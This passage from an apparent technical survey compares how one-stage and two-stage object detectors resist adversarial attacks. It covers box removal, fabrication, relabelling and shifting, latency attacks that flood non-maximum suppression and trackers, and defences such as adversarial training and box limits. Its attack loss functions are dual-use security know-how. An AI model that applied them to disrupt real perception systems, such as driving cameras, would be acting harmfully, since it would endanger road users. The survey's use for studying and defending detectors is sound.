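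This argument is a deduction about two outcomes in the same detector. It does not show that Faster R-CNN loses more real objects than SSD, because that depends on how easily each of Faster R-CNN's stages errs compared with SSD's single prediction. If SSD errs 90 percent of the time under the same attack, it does worse on both outcomes.

Phantom proposals can also remove real detections. The second stage receives only about 300 proposals, so high-scoring boxes over empty road could push a pedestrian's proposals off the list, even if the second stage rejects every phantom. This too is a deduction, and it applies most strongly to detectors that use a shorter list for speed.

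Two earlier results are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Attacking only the RPN's outputs nearly disabled Faster R-CNN. The phantom-box term of the faint background patches did more damage to one-stage detectors, though under a looser distortion limit.

### TOG

A fairer comparison needs the same attack on both designs, with a separate objective for each outcome. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", proposed such a family of attacks for one-stage detectors. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) refined the objectives and extended the attacks to Faster R-CNN.

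Their removal and fabrication attacks use the part of the training loss that concerns objectness, computed as if the image contained no objects:

L_empty = −Σ log(1 − C)

C is the objectness score of each box. A box with a score of 0.9 adds 2.3 to L_empty, and a box with a score of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The attack removes objects by minimising L_empty, which lowers the scores, and fabricates objects by maximising it. The mislabelling attack uses the complete training loss, but gives each detected object a false class and leaves its box unchanged. Minimising this loss makes the detector more confident in the false class. SSD has no separate objectness score, but its background probability carries the same information.

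Chow and colleagues ran each attack for ten steps on the full PASCAL VOC test set, changing each pixel value by at most about 8/255. The table gives mAP in percent. In the last two columns, the false class was the wrong class to which the detector gave either the highest or the lowest probability.

| Detector | Backbone | No attack | Removal | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
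|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | VGG-16 | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| SSD300 | VGG-16 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | VGG-16 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |

The results for the three detectors with VGG-16 differ in the direction expected from the two-filter argument. Removal reduced Faster R-CNN's score to almost nothing but left SSD with about 6 percent, while fabrication left Faster R-CNN with a slightly higher score than SSD. But removal was almost as effective against the one-stage YOLOv3 as against Faster R-CNN, so the difference may be peculiar to SSD. The detectors also used images of different sizes, and all the scores are so close to zero that differences of a point or two mean little.

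mAP is an indirect measure of fabrication in any case, so Chow and colleagues also counted detections. The fabrication attack greatly increased their number on YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and access to every pixel can therefore get phantom boxes through both stages.

### Daedalus

NMS limits fabrication by deleting phantom boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one of the same class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, found a way around this: their attack shrinks the boxes until they barely overlap, so NMS keeps them. The loss is the average over all boxes of

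(c − 1)² + (wh / WH)²

Here c is the box's confidence, w and h are its width and height, and W and H are the width and height of the image. Minimising the first term pushes the confidence towards 1, and minimising the second pushes the box's area towards 0.

In the earlier NMS example, boxes A and B measured 100 by 100 pixels and their centres were 20 pixels apart, so NMS deleted B. If both shrink to 40 by 40 around the same centres, they share 800 pixels and together cover 2,400, so their IoU is 0.33 and NMS keeps both. At 20 by 20, they no longer overlap.

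Wang and colleagues also tried directly minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 boxes for a 416 by 416 image, which can form up to 57 million pairs. In a test on ten images, the version that only shrinks boxes took 22 minutes per image, compared with 40 for the pairwise version, and succeeded more often at the stronger settings.

Under the attack, at least 90 percent of the boxes YOLOv3 reported were false even at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9 percent were false at stronger ones. mAP fell from between 45 and 59 percent to at most 17.8 percent, and to 0 at all but the weakest settings. The attack also defeated soft-NMS, a variant of NMS that lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. These results come from small samples of 10 COCO images per setting, with 100 images at two of the settings. The strongest settings required far larger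 changes to the image than the weaker ones.

Daedalus also worked on SSD and RetinaNet, and in one example a single altered image fooled SSD, RetinaNet and YOLOv3. Wang and colleagues tested no two-stage detector, but the attack should be harder on Faster R-CNN. Shrunken proposals would also survive the RPN's NMS, but only 300 would reach the second stage, which would still have to assign each one a class and keep its box small.

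SSD caps its output at 200 detections and YOLO26 at 300, which limits the flood of boxes. If a detector has no NMS, an attacker would not need to shrink the boxes, because no later step deletes duplicates. Only the detector's training keeps neighbouring positions from detecting the same object. The flood can also slow a detector down, but *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* notes that Wang and colleagues presented Daedalus as an attack on integrity.

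### Relabelling and DAG

To change an object's class in Faster R-CNN, an attacker needs the RPN to still propose the object and the second stage to misclassify it. In SSD, the attacker only has to change one set of class scores for each box. In both designs, the attacker has to change all the overlapping boxes, as with removal. The boxes should also get the same false class, because the final NMS runs separately for each class. If some boxes around a car are labelled "boat" and others "chair", NMS keeps one of each. If one box is still labelled "car" with high confidence, the correct detection also stays in the output.

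Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed DAG (dense adversary generation) to relabel many proposals together. For each image, DAG randomly assigns every class a false one and uses the same false class for all proposals of that class. The loss is

L = Σ (f_true − f_false)

where the two terms are the raw scores of a proposal's true and false class. If a proposal scores 6 for "car" and 1 for "boat", it adds 5. Once "car" no longer has the highest score, DAG drops the proposal from the sum and works on the rest, for up to 150 steps. The false class can also be background, in which case the aim is removal.

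When DAG changes the image, it also changes the RPN's proposals, a complication that doesn't arise with one-stage detectors. Xie and colleagues found that the second stage might still classify the new proposals correctly. They therefore raised the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while computing the perturbation, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset horizontally, NMS deletes one of them when the offset is less than about 18 pixels at a threshold of 0.7, or about 5 pixels at 0.9. With the higher threshold, any new proposal is therefore likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked. DAG ignores proposals that barely overlap an object or have a low score for its true class.

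On PASCAL VOC 2007, DAG reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 69.1 to 5.9 percent with VGG-16, and from 58.7 to 3.6 percent with a smaller backbone. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbation, the VGG-16 version's mAP was 68.7 percent, so the effect depends on the perturbation's pattern, not just its size. Attacking a denser set of proposals also made the perturbation stronger. This result supports the idea that errors spread to neighbouring boxes, which makes removal easier than the calculation with 30 independent boxes suggests.

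Chow and colleagues measured relabelling directly because mAP doesn't distinguish the intended false label from other errors. They counted a success only if the box stayed in place and took on the chosen class. When the target was the least likely class, TOG succeeded on fewer than 80 percent of objects, although nearly all received some wrong label. When the target was the most likely wrong class, most of the mislabelled objects received that class. It is easier to make a detector label a dog as a cat than as an aeroplane.

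An attacker who doesn't know the model has less control over the outcome. In one example, Chow and colleagues altered an image so that SSD300 reported a person and a bicycle as buses. Given the same image, SSD512, which shares SSD300's design and backbone, instead reported objects that weren't there.

### Moving a box

An attacker can also move a box by changing the offsets that the detector predicts. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) shifts boxes sideways with the loss

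L = Σ w · t_x

Here t_x is the predicted horizontal offset of a box and w is its IoU with the target object's box, so the boxes that fit the object best get the most weight. The attack has to move these boxes together. If only the highest-scoring box moves far away, it no longer overlaps the others, and NMS keeps one of them in the original position. The detector then reports both the correct box and a false box beside it.

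SSD adjusts each box once and Faster R-CNN twice. Cascade R-CNN uses a sequence of heads, each of which refines the previous result. According to *Enhancing Your Trained DETRs with Box Refinement* (2023), these heads are trained with increasing IoU thresholds, so each one specialises in more accurate boxes than the last.

Whether the extra steps undo an attack depends on how much new error the perturbation adds at each step. In a simple model, the error after a step is

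e_new = r · e_old + a

where r is the share of the old error that remains and a is the error that the perturbation adds. Take the 330-pixel-wide car from the earlier example, with a proposal that is 72 pixels too far to the right, and let each step halve the old error:

| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error if later steps are intact (a = 0) | 72 px | 36 px | 18 px | 9 px |
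| IoU with the car | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Error if each step adds 40 px | 72 px | 76 px | 78 px | 79 px |
| IoU with the car | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Refinement helps here only if each step adds less than 36 pixels, which is not guaranteed because all the heads work from features that the same perturbation has distorted. *Object Detection in 20 Years* reports that repeated adjustment can make a box less accurate even without an attack.

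Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, tested an attack with a box-moving term on detectors of both kinds. It pulls the top-left and bottom-right corners of each box towards the top-left corner of the image, so the box shrinks as it moves. Other terms lower the score of the true class, raise that of background and concentrate the changes in fine detail. With a limit of 8/255, mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell as follows:

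| Detector | Box adjustment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | once | 53.3 | 0.6 |
| VFNet, one-stage | repeated | 51.3 | 5.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | twice | 51.0 | 0.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | repeated | 51.3 | 0.3 |
| Deformable DETR | depends on the version | 60.8 | 1.7 |

Cascade R-CNN did no better than Faster R-CNN against the full attack, so repeated refinement gave no visible protection. The attack depended more on its class term than on its box-moving term. The full attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.38 percent. Without the box-moving term, mAP was 0.41 percent, and without the class term it was 8.67 percent. Even without the class term, the attack removed more than 80 percent of Faster R-CNN's score, although the detector adjusts its boxes a second time. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat this test on Cascade R-CNN or a one-stage detector, so the results don't show which design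 best resists an attack on box positions alone.

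## Can an attacker slow the system down?

An attacker can slow down a detector that uses non-maximum suppression (NMS) by making it produce many false boxes, which NMS then has to compare with one another. In published tests, such attacks made YOLO detectors about ten times slower on a small embedded computer and up to about six times slower on larger graphics cards. Detectors without NMS take the same time whatever the image contains, but the software that tracks their detections can still slow down.

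### Why attackers target NMS

A YOLO detector makes the same number of predictions for every image of a given size, so its network does as much work on an empty road as on a crowded one. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) first tried to slow the network by increasing the number of non-zero values inside it, since some hardware skips zeros. This failed because ordinary images already make most of these values non-zero. They then targeted NMS, whose work depends on the number of candidates, which are the boxes that pass the confidence threshold.

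If no two of the n candidates overlap enough for NMS to delete one, NMS makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, as with the thousand boxes in the earlier example. Doubling the number of candidates therefore roughly quadruples the work. Shapira and colleagues call this worst case factorial, which would mean 3.6 million steps for ten boxes instead of 45. But the procedure they describe removes one box per round, so the number of comparisons grows quadratically.

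Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, timed NMS on a Jetson NX, a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras. With few candidates, fixed overheads dominated and the time hardly changed. Above a number N that depends on the hardware, it grew with the square of n:

T_NMS ≈ T_base if n ≤ N, and αn² if n > N

They also tested whether the number of boxes NMS keeps affects the time. If NMS receives n boxes and keeps b of them, the time above N is approximately s(n² + bn), where s is a constant. Keeping every box (b = n) takes only about twice as long as deleting nearly all of them, while adding candidates increased the time by up to 20 times. An attacker who wants delay therefore gains much more from adding boxes than from making NMS keep them.

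### Phantom Sponges and Overload

Phantom Sponges uses one perturbation for all images, so an attacker can add it to live video without computing a new one for each frame. Its loss has three terms. The first raises the confidence of boxes below the threshold, the second shrinks boxes so that fewer overlap, and the third preserves the original detections so that the attack is harder to notice. With a threshold of 0.25, a box with a confidence of 0.05 adds 0.20 to the first term, and a box above the threshold adds nothing because it already enters NMS.

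On driving images, a version of the attack that preserved 77 percent of YOLOv5s's original detections increased the number of candidates from 80 to 9,000 and NMS time from 2.2 to 13 ms. The strongest version produced 19,200 candidates but preserved only 18 percent of the original detections. On 15 driving videos, the strongest version increased the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 ms, which cut the speed from about 40 to 16 frames per second.

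Overload drops the second and third terms and only raises confidence. It computes a separate perturbation for each image, divides the image into a grid and concentrates on cells with room for more boxes. On the Jetson NX, the median time for YOLOv5s rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms. When Chen and colleagues changed the IoU threshold so that NMS deleted nearly all the boxes, the median was still 200 ms, compared with 245 ms when it deleted none.

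The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 images through YOLOv5s on four devices:

| Hardware | Normal, ms per image | Under attack, ms per image | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 | 230 | 10.0× |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 | 5.6× |
| Nvidia A10 | 14 | 52 | 3.7× |
| Nvidia A100 | 16 | 54 | 3.4× |

The A100 slowed down even though it is a powerful data-centre card. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to moving data between the graphics card and the main processor, which becomes the bottleneck on larger cards, where the comparisons are fast. On small devices, the comparisons take most of the time.

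An attacker also doesn't need to alter every image. When a quarter of the images were adversarial, the Jetson's speed fell from 43.5 to 12.3 images per second.

### Groundswell: 36,000 times as many pairs, 2.7 times the delay

Xia, Gao and Shi introduced Groundswell in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*. The attack also uses one perturbation for all images, and it exploits the fact that most objects in driving images appear near the middle. In their dataset, a horizontal band covering 30 percent of the image contained over 71 percent of the objects. Groundswell can leave such a band unchanged and put its phantom boxes in the sky and on the road surface.

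The table shows three versions of the attack on YOLOv5s, which differ in the size of the band they leave unchanged. The graphics card was an RTX 3090. The number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2.

| Attack | Candidates | Possible pairs | NMS, ms | Total, ms | Original detections preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 5,050 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| Large band unchanged | 13,000 | 84 million | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64% |
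| Smaller band unchanged | 17,300 | 150 million | 23.8 | 38.4 | 38% |
| No band | 19,000 | 180 million | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18% |

In the strongest version, the number of pairs grew about 36,000-fold, but NMS took only 18 times as long and the whole detector took 2.7 times as long.

NMS time grew much less than the number of pairs because the original 1.7 ms was mostly fixed overhead. If the 5,050 comparisons had taken all of that time, 180 million would have taken about a minute. The attack added 29 ms, or about 0.16 billionths of a second per pair. A graphics card can reach this rate because it makes many comparisons at once.

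Total time grew even less because the rest of the detector does the same work as before. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes it s times slower, the total slowdown is

S = 1 + f(s − 1)

Here f = 1.7/15.2 = 0.11 and s = 18, which gives a slowdown of 2.9. The measured slowdown is slightly lower because the steps other than NMS took about 3 ms less during the attack, probably due to timing variation.

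Newer YOLO models slowed down less. The strongest version of the attack increased the total time from 12.8 to 18.2 ms for YOLOv8s and from 15.3 to 20.9 ms for the small YOLO11. These models make predictions at only 8,400 positions, and the attack produced 6,400 candidates on YOLOv8s and 7,500 on YOLO11.

Xia and colleagues cite 30 ms as the limit for perception in highly automated driving. On the RTX 3090, Groundswell exceeded this limit only in versions that made YOLOv5s lose more than 60 percent of its original detections, so a monitor that checks for sudden changes in the detections might notice the attack before the delay mattered. The researchers ran all their tests digitally, and even in these tests, darkening the images by a fifth of the brightness range reduced the number of candidates from about 15,500 to 6,100. Training the perturbation on images of varying brightness raised the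 number for the darkened images to about 9,600.

### Is a two-stage detector easier to delay?

*Phantom Sponges*, *Overload* and the Groundswell paper report timings only for YOLO models, so the following is deduced from the design of Faster R-CNN, not measured. A two-stage detector does extra work on each proposed region, which might make it easy to slow down.

An attacker could try to increase the work in three places. The first is the NMS step in the region proposal network (RPN). For the earlier street photograph, this step receives all 21,600 boxes whatever the image shows, so an attacker can change only how many survive. Normally, about 2,000 do. If all 21,600 survived, the formula from *Overload* suggests that this step would take at most about 1.8 times as long.

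The second place an attacker could add delay is the work on each region. Faster R-CNN usually fills its list of 300 proposals on any image, and an attacker can then change which regions are on the list but not how many. The attacker can add delay only if the software also drops proposals with low objectness scores. Suppose an ordinary image leaves 50 proposals and an attack fills the list. By the earlier estimates, the total time would rise from 180 to 198 ms with VGG-16 but would triple with Inception ResNet, whose second stage does far more work per region. With either network, the delay stops growing at 300 proposals.

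The last place an attacker could slow the system down is the final NMS, which compares at most 300 boxes per class. With 20 classes, that makes at most 897,000 pairs, or half a percent of the number in the strongest Groundswell attack.

Faster R-CNN is therefore probably harder to delay than YOLOv5, but only because it processes a full list of proposals for every image, even one of an empty road. One-stage detectors can have similar limits. For example, RetinaNet passes at most 5,000 boxes to NMS, which form 12.5 million pairs, about 7 percent of Groundswell's total.

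The way a detector computes its scores also matters. In a small test on SSD, Overload produced only about 300 to 1,000 candidates. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SSD's class probabilities, which must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. They also say their loss doesn't suit two-stage detectors because it can't directly provide a gradient through both stages. Other attacks have computed gradients for Faster R-CNN, so this is a limit of their loss more than of the two-stage design.

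### Evidence that the threat is smaller in practice

*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) introduced EVADE, a framework for testing whether an attack is practical, and concluded that attacks on NMS have "very limited negative effects" in realistic settings. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes the tests, which covered four attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, with 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer to other YOLO versions or model sizes. The universal perturbations also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. The attacks still worked on the same model after its conversion to another file format.

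The original papers also found poor transfer between models. A Phantom Sponges perturbation trained on YOLOv5s produced only 10 candidates on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4. Chen and colleagues found no transfer even between YOLOv5 models of different sizes. But when Shapira and colleagues trained one perturbation on all three models together (YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s), it produced 11,800 to 14,500 candidates on each. An attacker therefore needs to know the exact model or have a short list that includes it. This is sometimes realistic because, as Xia and colleagues point out, some systems use publicly available weights.

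EVADE based its conclusion about hardware on a calculation, timing NMS with artificial boxes on each platform and comparing the results with time limits of 100 to 500 ms. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attack could supply enough candidates to exceed these limits, because YOLOv5 produces at most about 25,000 and YOLOv8 about 8,000. On an ordinary processor, an attack could make NMS take up to 2 seconds with YOLOv5, but less than 500 ms with YOLOv8.

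Much of the disagreement comes from different time limits. Groundswell's 41.4 ms exceeds a limit of 30 ms but is far below 100 ms. Overload's median of 218 ms on the Jetson NX is above the lower end of EVADE's range, so the conclusion about graphics processors may not hold for every small device.

### Limiting boxes before or after NMS

Ultralytics' YOLO software has two limits on the number of boxes. One applies to boxes that enter NMS and is set at 30,000, which has no effect because the models produce fewer. The other applies to boxes that leave NMS and is 300 by default. Only a limit on the boxes that enter can reduce the work of NMS, as this calculation for 19,000 candidates shows:

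| Limit | Pairs that NMS may have to compare | Most boxes passed on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 million | 19,000 |
| 1,000 boxes may enter | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| 300 boxes may leave | 180 million | 300 |

EVADE's main remedy was to lower the limit on boxes leaving NMS from 300 to 10. This reduced the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, close to the 5 on normal images. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* points out that the drop does not show NMS ran faster, because the software applies the limit after NMS has processed all the candidates. The limit does protect later steps, which receive fewer boxes.

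Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS prevents the delay, but Shapira and colleagues warn that it may discard real objects. If the software keeps the boxes with the highest confidence, a car with a confidence of 0.8 would probably still be detected during a Phantom Sponges attack, because the attack's loss stops raising a phantom box's confidence at 0.25. However, an attacker who knew about the limit could aim for higher scores. Shapira and colleagues similarly object to stopping detection after a fixed time, because a system that abandons a frame has lost availability, which was the attacker's goal.

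### Without NMS, the tracker can slow down

A detector without NMS doesn't have this weakness. Wang and colleagues timed DETR and RT-DETR on images with up to 100 copies of an object, and the time hardly changed. They used ordinary objects rather than phantom boxes, but both detectors process a fixed number of queries in either case.

In a car or a surveillance system, the detections often go to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. The tracker predicts where every tracked object will be, compares each prediction with each new detection and finds the best pairing. With 10 tracked objects and 10 detections, it makes 100 comparisons. If phantom boxes raise both numbers to 50, it makes 2,500, and the work of finding the best pairing can grow even faster. Trackers also keep unmatched objects for a while (30 frames in the tests described next), so phantoms can accumulate.

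In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three NMS-free detectors through this weakness. Their loss favors perturbations that raise more boxes above the confidence threshold and spread them across the image. Spreading the boxes creates more tracked objects, because phantom boxes in the same place may be tracked as one. They trained one perturbation for each combination of detector and attack strength, and tested each on 593 new frames from driving videos. The detectors and trackers ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, which is more powerful than the Jetson NX.

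Detector time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times its normal value in every test. The table shows the total detector and tracker time, as a multiple of its normal value, for two widely used trackers. A frame missed its deadline if it took more than 33 ms.

| Detector | Tracker | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 32/255 | Missed deadlines at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, nano | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 6.90× | 62% |
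| YOLO26, nano | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR, large | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 1.90× | 26% |
| YOLOv10, nano | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26, nano | OC-SORT | 1.37× | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR, large | OC-SORT | 1.11× | 2.19× | 78% |

With perturbations limited to 8/255, no frame missed its deadline with either tracker. A limit of 32/255 allows changes four times as large, and Gu and colleagues describe it as a stress test. The serious delays therefore come from perturbations well beyond the usual limit for inconspicuous changes.

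RT-DETR had the smallest relative slowdowns partly because the detector takes most of the total time. In another run at 8/255, the attack raised RT-DETR's detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and made ByteTrack take 2.2 times as long, but total time rose by only 22 percent. By the formula for S, ByteTrack accounted for about 18 percent of the total time without the attack.

A small slowdown can still matter if the system has little time to spare. A third tracker, BoT-SORT, can correct for camera movement, but the correction takes a long time regardless of the number of detections. With it on, RT-DETR missed 70 percent of its deadlines at 4/255, even though the attack had almost no effect on speed. At 8/255, the total time was only 1.06 times normal, but RT-DETR missed 85 percent of its deadlines.

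The attacker needs knowledge of the model and the ability to alter the image digitally between the camera and the detector. Many of the phantom boxes belonged to classes such as chairs and umbrellas, which a driving system could discard before tracking. Some systems also run the detector on one frame while the tracker processes the previous one, so a slower tracker reduces the frame rate only when it takes longer than the detector.

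### Training a detector to resist phantom boxes

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent phantom boxes from arising at all. Their method, Underload, is a form of adversarial training, which means that the detector learns from attacked images with the correct answers. They found that latency attacks create phantom boxes in the background first, because smaller changes are enough there. Underload therefore begins by perturbing only the background during training and then gradually extends the perturbation into the objects. Training stops when the expected number of candidates n is low enough for the hardware:

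αn²/S + βn/B < T − T_backbone

The first term is the time for comparisons, which the device makes at speed S. The second is the time for moving data at bandwidth B. The right-hand side is the time left for NMS if each frame may take T in total. α and β are constants.

On a Jetson Orin NX, Underload restored the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. The cost is lower accuracy on normal images. This table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv5s, with and without the Overload attack:

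| Dataset | Standard, no attack | Underload, no attack | Standard, attacked | Underload, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD, driving | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

The loss of 16 points on driving images is a serious drawback for a system that may never face an attack. The benefit in speed also depends on the model. On the same Jetson, with software optimised for the device, Overload raised the time from 19.2 to 87.7 ms for YOLOv5s but only from 18.2 to 21.7 ms for YOLOv8s. For YOLOv8s, the stronger reason to use Underload is that it raised accuracy under attack from 5.7 to 36.0 on driving images. Wang and colleagues tested three existing attacks but did not test an attack designed to get around their defence.

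Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) strengthened Phantom Sponges and proposed a defence that reduced NMS time under the stronger attack by up to 90 percent. Gu and colleagues describe this defence as resizing the input image.

### Limiting what the tracker receives

None of these defences limits the number of detections that an NMS-free detector sends to its tracker. Gu and colleagues therefore placed a limit between the two, which passes on only the detections with the highest confidence. They tested it with ByteTrack against the attack at 8/255:

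| Detector | Most detections per frame | Total time under attack | Normal detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | no limit | 1.08× | 100% |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 1.07× | 97% |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 1.01× | 42% |
| YOLO26 | no limit | 1.17× | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 1.10× | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 1.03× | 67% |

The strictest limits nearly eliminated the delay, but the loss of detections outweighed the benefit. RT-DETR lost 58 percent of its normal detections to avoid an 8 percent delay that had caused no missed deadlines. A limit should be more useful against the attack at 32/255, but Gu and colleagues did not test this. They also counted the remaining detections without checking whether these included the pedestrians and cars that matter most.

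Phantom boxes can accumulate in the tracker over time even if the system limits the number of detections per frame. If 10 new phantom boxes reach the tracker in every frame and it keeps each for 30 frames, it can end up with about 300 false objects. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, SlowTrack, an earlier attack on trackers, still worked when the system passed on at most 500 detections per frame. To prevent this buildup, the tracker also needs a rule for deleting objects that are not detected again.

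## Are two-stage detectors harder to fool?

With the same backbone, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN loses about as much accuracy under attack as some one-stage detectors and less than others. Several research groups have reported that two-stage detectors are harder to fool, but they compared models with different backbones. An attacker who knows the model and can change the whole image can disable either design.

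### Where the claim comes from

Nguyen and colleagues repeat the claim in their survey and trace it to a competition entry. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020), in *DPAttack*, tried to hide the objects in COCO images by changing less than 2 percent of the pixels, in fewer than ten patches. They drew thin lines across each object so that a few pixels would affect many cells of the feature map. Their loss was

L = Σ max(0, s − t)

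where s is a box's score for a class and t is the confidence threshold. Boxes below the threshold add nothing, so the attack concentrates on boxes that the detector would still report.

The attack counted as a success only if every box in the image disappeared. "Boxes left" in the table is the number of boxes after the attack as a share of the number before. All figures are percentages.

| Pattern on each object | Success, YOLOv4 | Success, Faster R-CNN | Boxes left, YOLOv4 | Boxes left, Faster R-CNN |
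|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Asteroid" shape, smaller version | 96.2 | 65.4 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| Grid, 1 line each way | 75.0 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 39.5 |
| Grid, 2 lines each way | 100 | 61.5 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Grid, 3 lines each way | 100 | 86.5 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Grid, 4 lines each way | 100 | 84.6 | 0 | 9.4 |

Faster R-CNN resisted every pattern better than YOLOv4, even though the attack changed slightly more pixels on its images. But the all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the gap. With the asteroid shape, the attack removed about 88 percent of Faster R-CNN's boxes and 97 percent of YOLOv4's. If an image has three boxes and each disappears independently, the chance of removing all three is 0.88³ = 68 percent for Faster R-CNN and 0.97³ = 91 percent for YOLOv4, so the gap grows from 9 points per box to 23 points per image.

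The sample may also be small. The competition had 1,000 images, but the success rates in the table match fractions of 52 (34/52 is 65.4 percent and 50/52 is 96.2 percent), which suggests they come from about 50 images.

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, the 2021 paper on moving boxes sideways, provides a second kind of evidence, based on patch size. Its attack searched each image for the smallest patches that would work, and the table gives their average area as a percentage of the object's area. Mask R-CNN is a two-stage detector that extends Faster R-CNN to also outline objects.

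| Task | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | SSD | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a person, COCO | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Shift a person's box, COCO | 13.9 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Hide a car, driving video | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Shift a car's box, driving video | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 11.7 |

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* concludes that two-stage detectors are harder to attack on every task. The last row contradicts this, because fooling YOLOv3 took the largest patches. The paper also reports results for four simpler patch layouts on the same task. With each, fooling the two one-stage detectors took larger patches on average than fooling the two-stage ones.

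The backbones also differed. Both two-stage detectors used ResNet-50, while SSD used VGG-16 and YOLOv3 used Darknet-53. The smaller patches in the first three rows could therefore reflect a weakness of VGG-16 and Darknet-53 rather than of one-stage detection.

### Does the receptive field explain the difference?

Wu and colleagues attribute their result to the spacing of the feature maps. Faster R-CNN's map has one cell for every 4 pixels in each direction, and YOLOv4's has one for every 32. They infer that Faster R-CNN's features have smaller receptive fields, so a local change disturbs fewer of them.

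However, the spacing of the cells doesn't determine the receptive field. Twenty layers with 3 by 3 filters and no downsampling have a spacing of 1 pixel and a receptive field 41 pixels wide. In VGG-16, the spacing is 16 pixels and the receptive field is 196 pixels wide.

The comparison also pairs Faster R-CNN's finest map with YOLOv4's coarsest, although YOLOv4 also makes predictions at spacings of 8 and 16 pixels. A Faster R-CNN with a 4-pixel map normally has a feature pyramid, which enlarges the coarse maps and adds them to the finer ones. Each cell of the finest map therefore has a receptive field at least as large as those of the coarse cells added to it.

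A small receptive field would mainly help against a patch far from the object. When Saha and colleagues shrank the receptive field of YOLOv2, a patch in the corner had no effect. The lines in DPAttack run across the object, so they lie inside the relevant receptive fields of both detectors.

The second part of the explanation is more plausible. Faster R-CNN's second stage pools features from the whole proposal, so undamaged parts of the object can still contribute to the classification. Suppose it divides each proposal into a 7 by 7 grid and each line stays within one row or column. One horizontal and one vertical line then cross 13 of the 49 cells (27 percent), two of each cross 24 (49 percent), three cross 33 (67 percent) and four cross 40 (82 percent). The attack's success rate against Faster R-CNN rose similarly, from 15 to 62 to 87 percent, then levelled off at 85.

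This only weakly supports the pooling explanation, because adding lines also changes more pixels, and success against YOLOv4 rose too. Each section's features also depend on pixels well outside the section. If the pooling keeps the largest value in each section, as in Fast R-CNN, one large false value can replace all the correct ones.

### Eight attack settings on two detectors

Nguyen and colleagues tested both designs under more uniform conditions. They ran five attack methods, in eight settings, on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, using pretrained models from the same software library and all 5,000 COCO validation images. Each attack ran for ten steps. Whole-image attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10/255, while the two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, had no limit on pixel changes.

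At an IoU threshold of 0.5, mAP without an attack was 58.1 percent for Faster R-CNN and 52.8 for YOLOv3. Because the starting scores differ, Nguyen and colleagues compared the share that each detector lost:

loss = 1 − (mAP under attack ÷ mAP without an attack)

Three of their printed losses conflict with the mAP scores printed beside them:

| Attack and detector | mAP under attack | Printed loss | Loss implied by the mAP |
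|---|---|---|---|
| TOG fabrication, Faster R-CNN | 45.0 | 14.77% | 22.5% |
| TOG untargeted, YOLOv3 | 21.7 | 60.22% | 58.9% |
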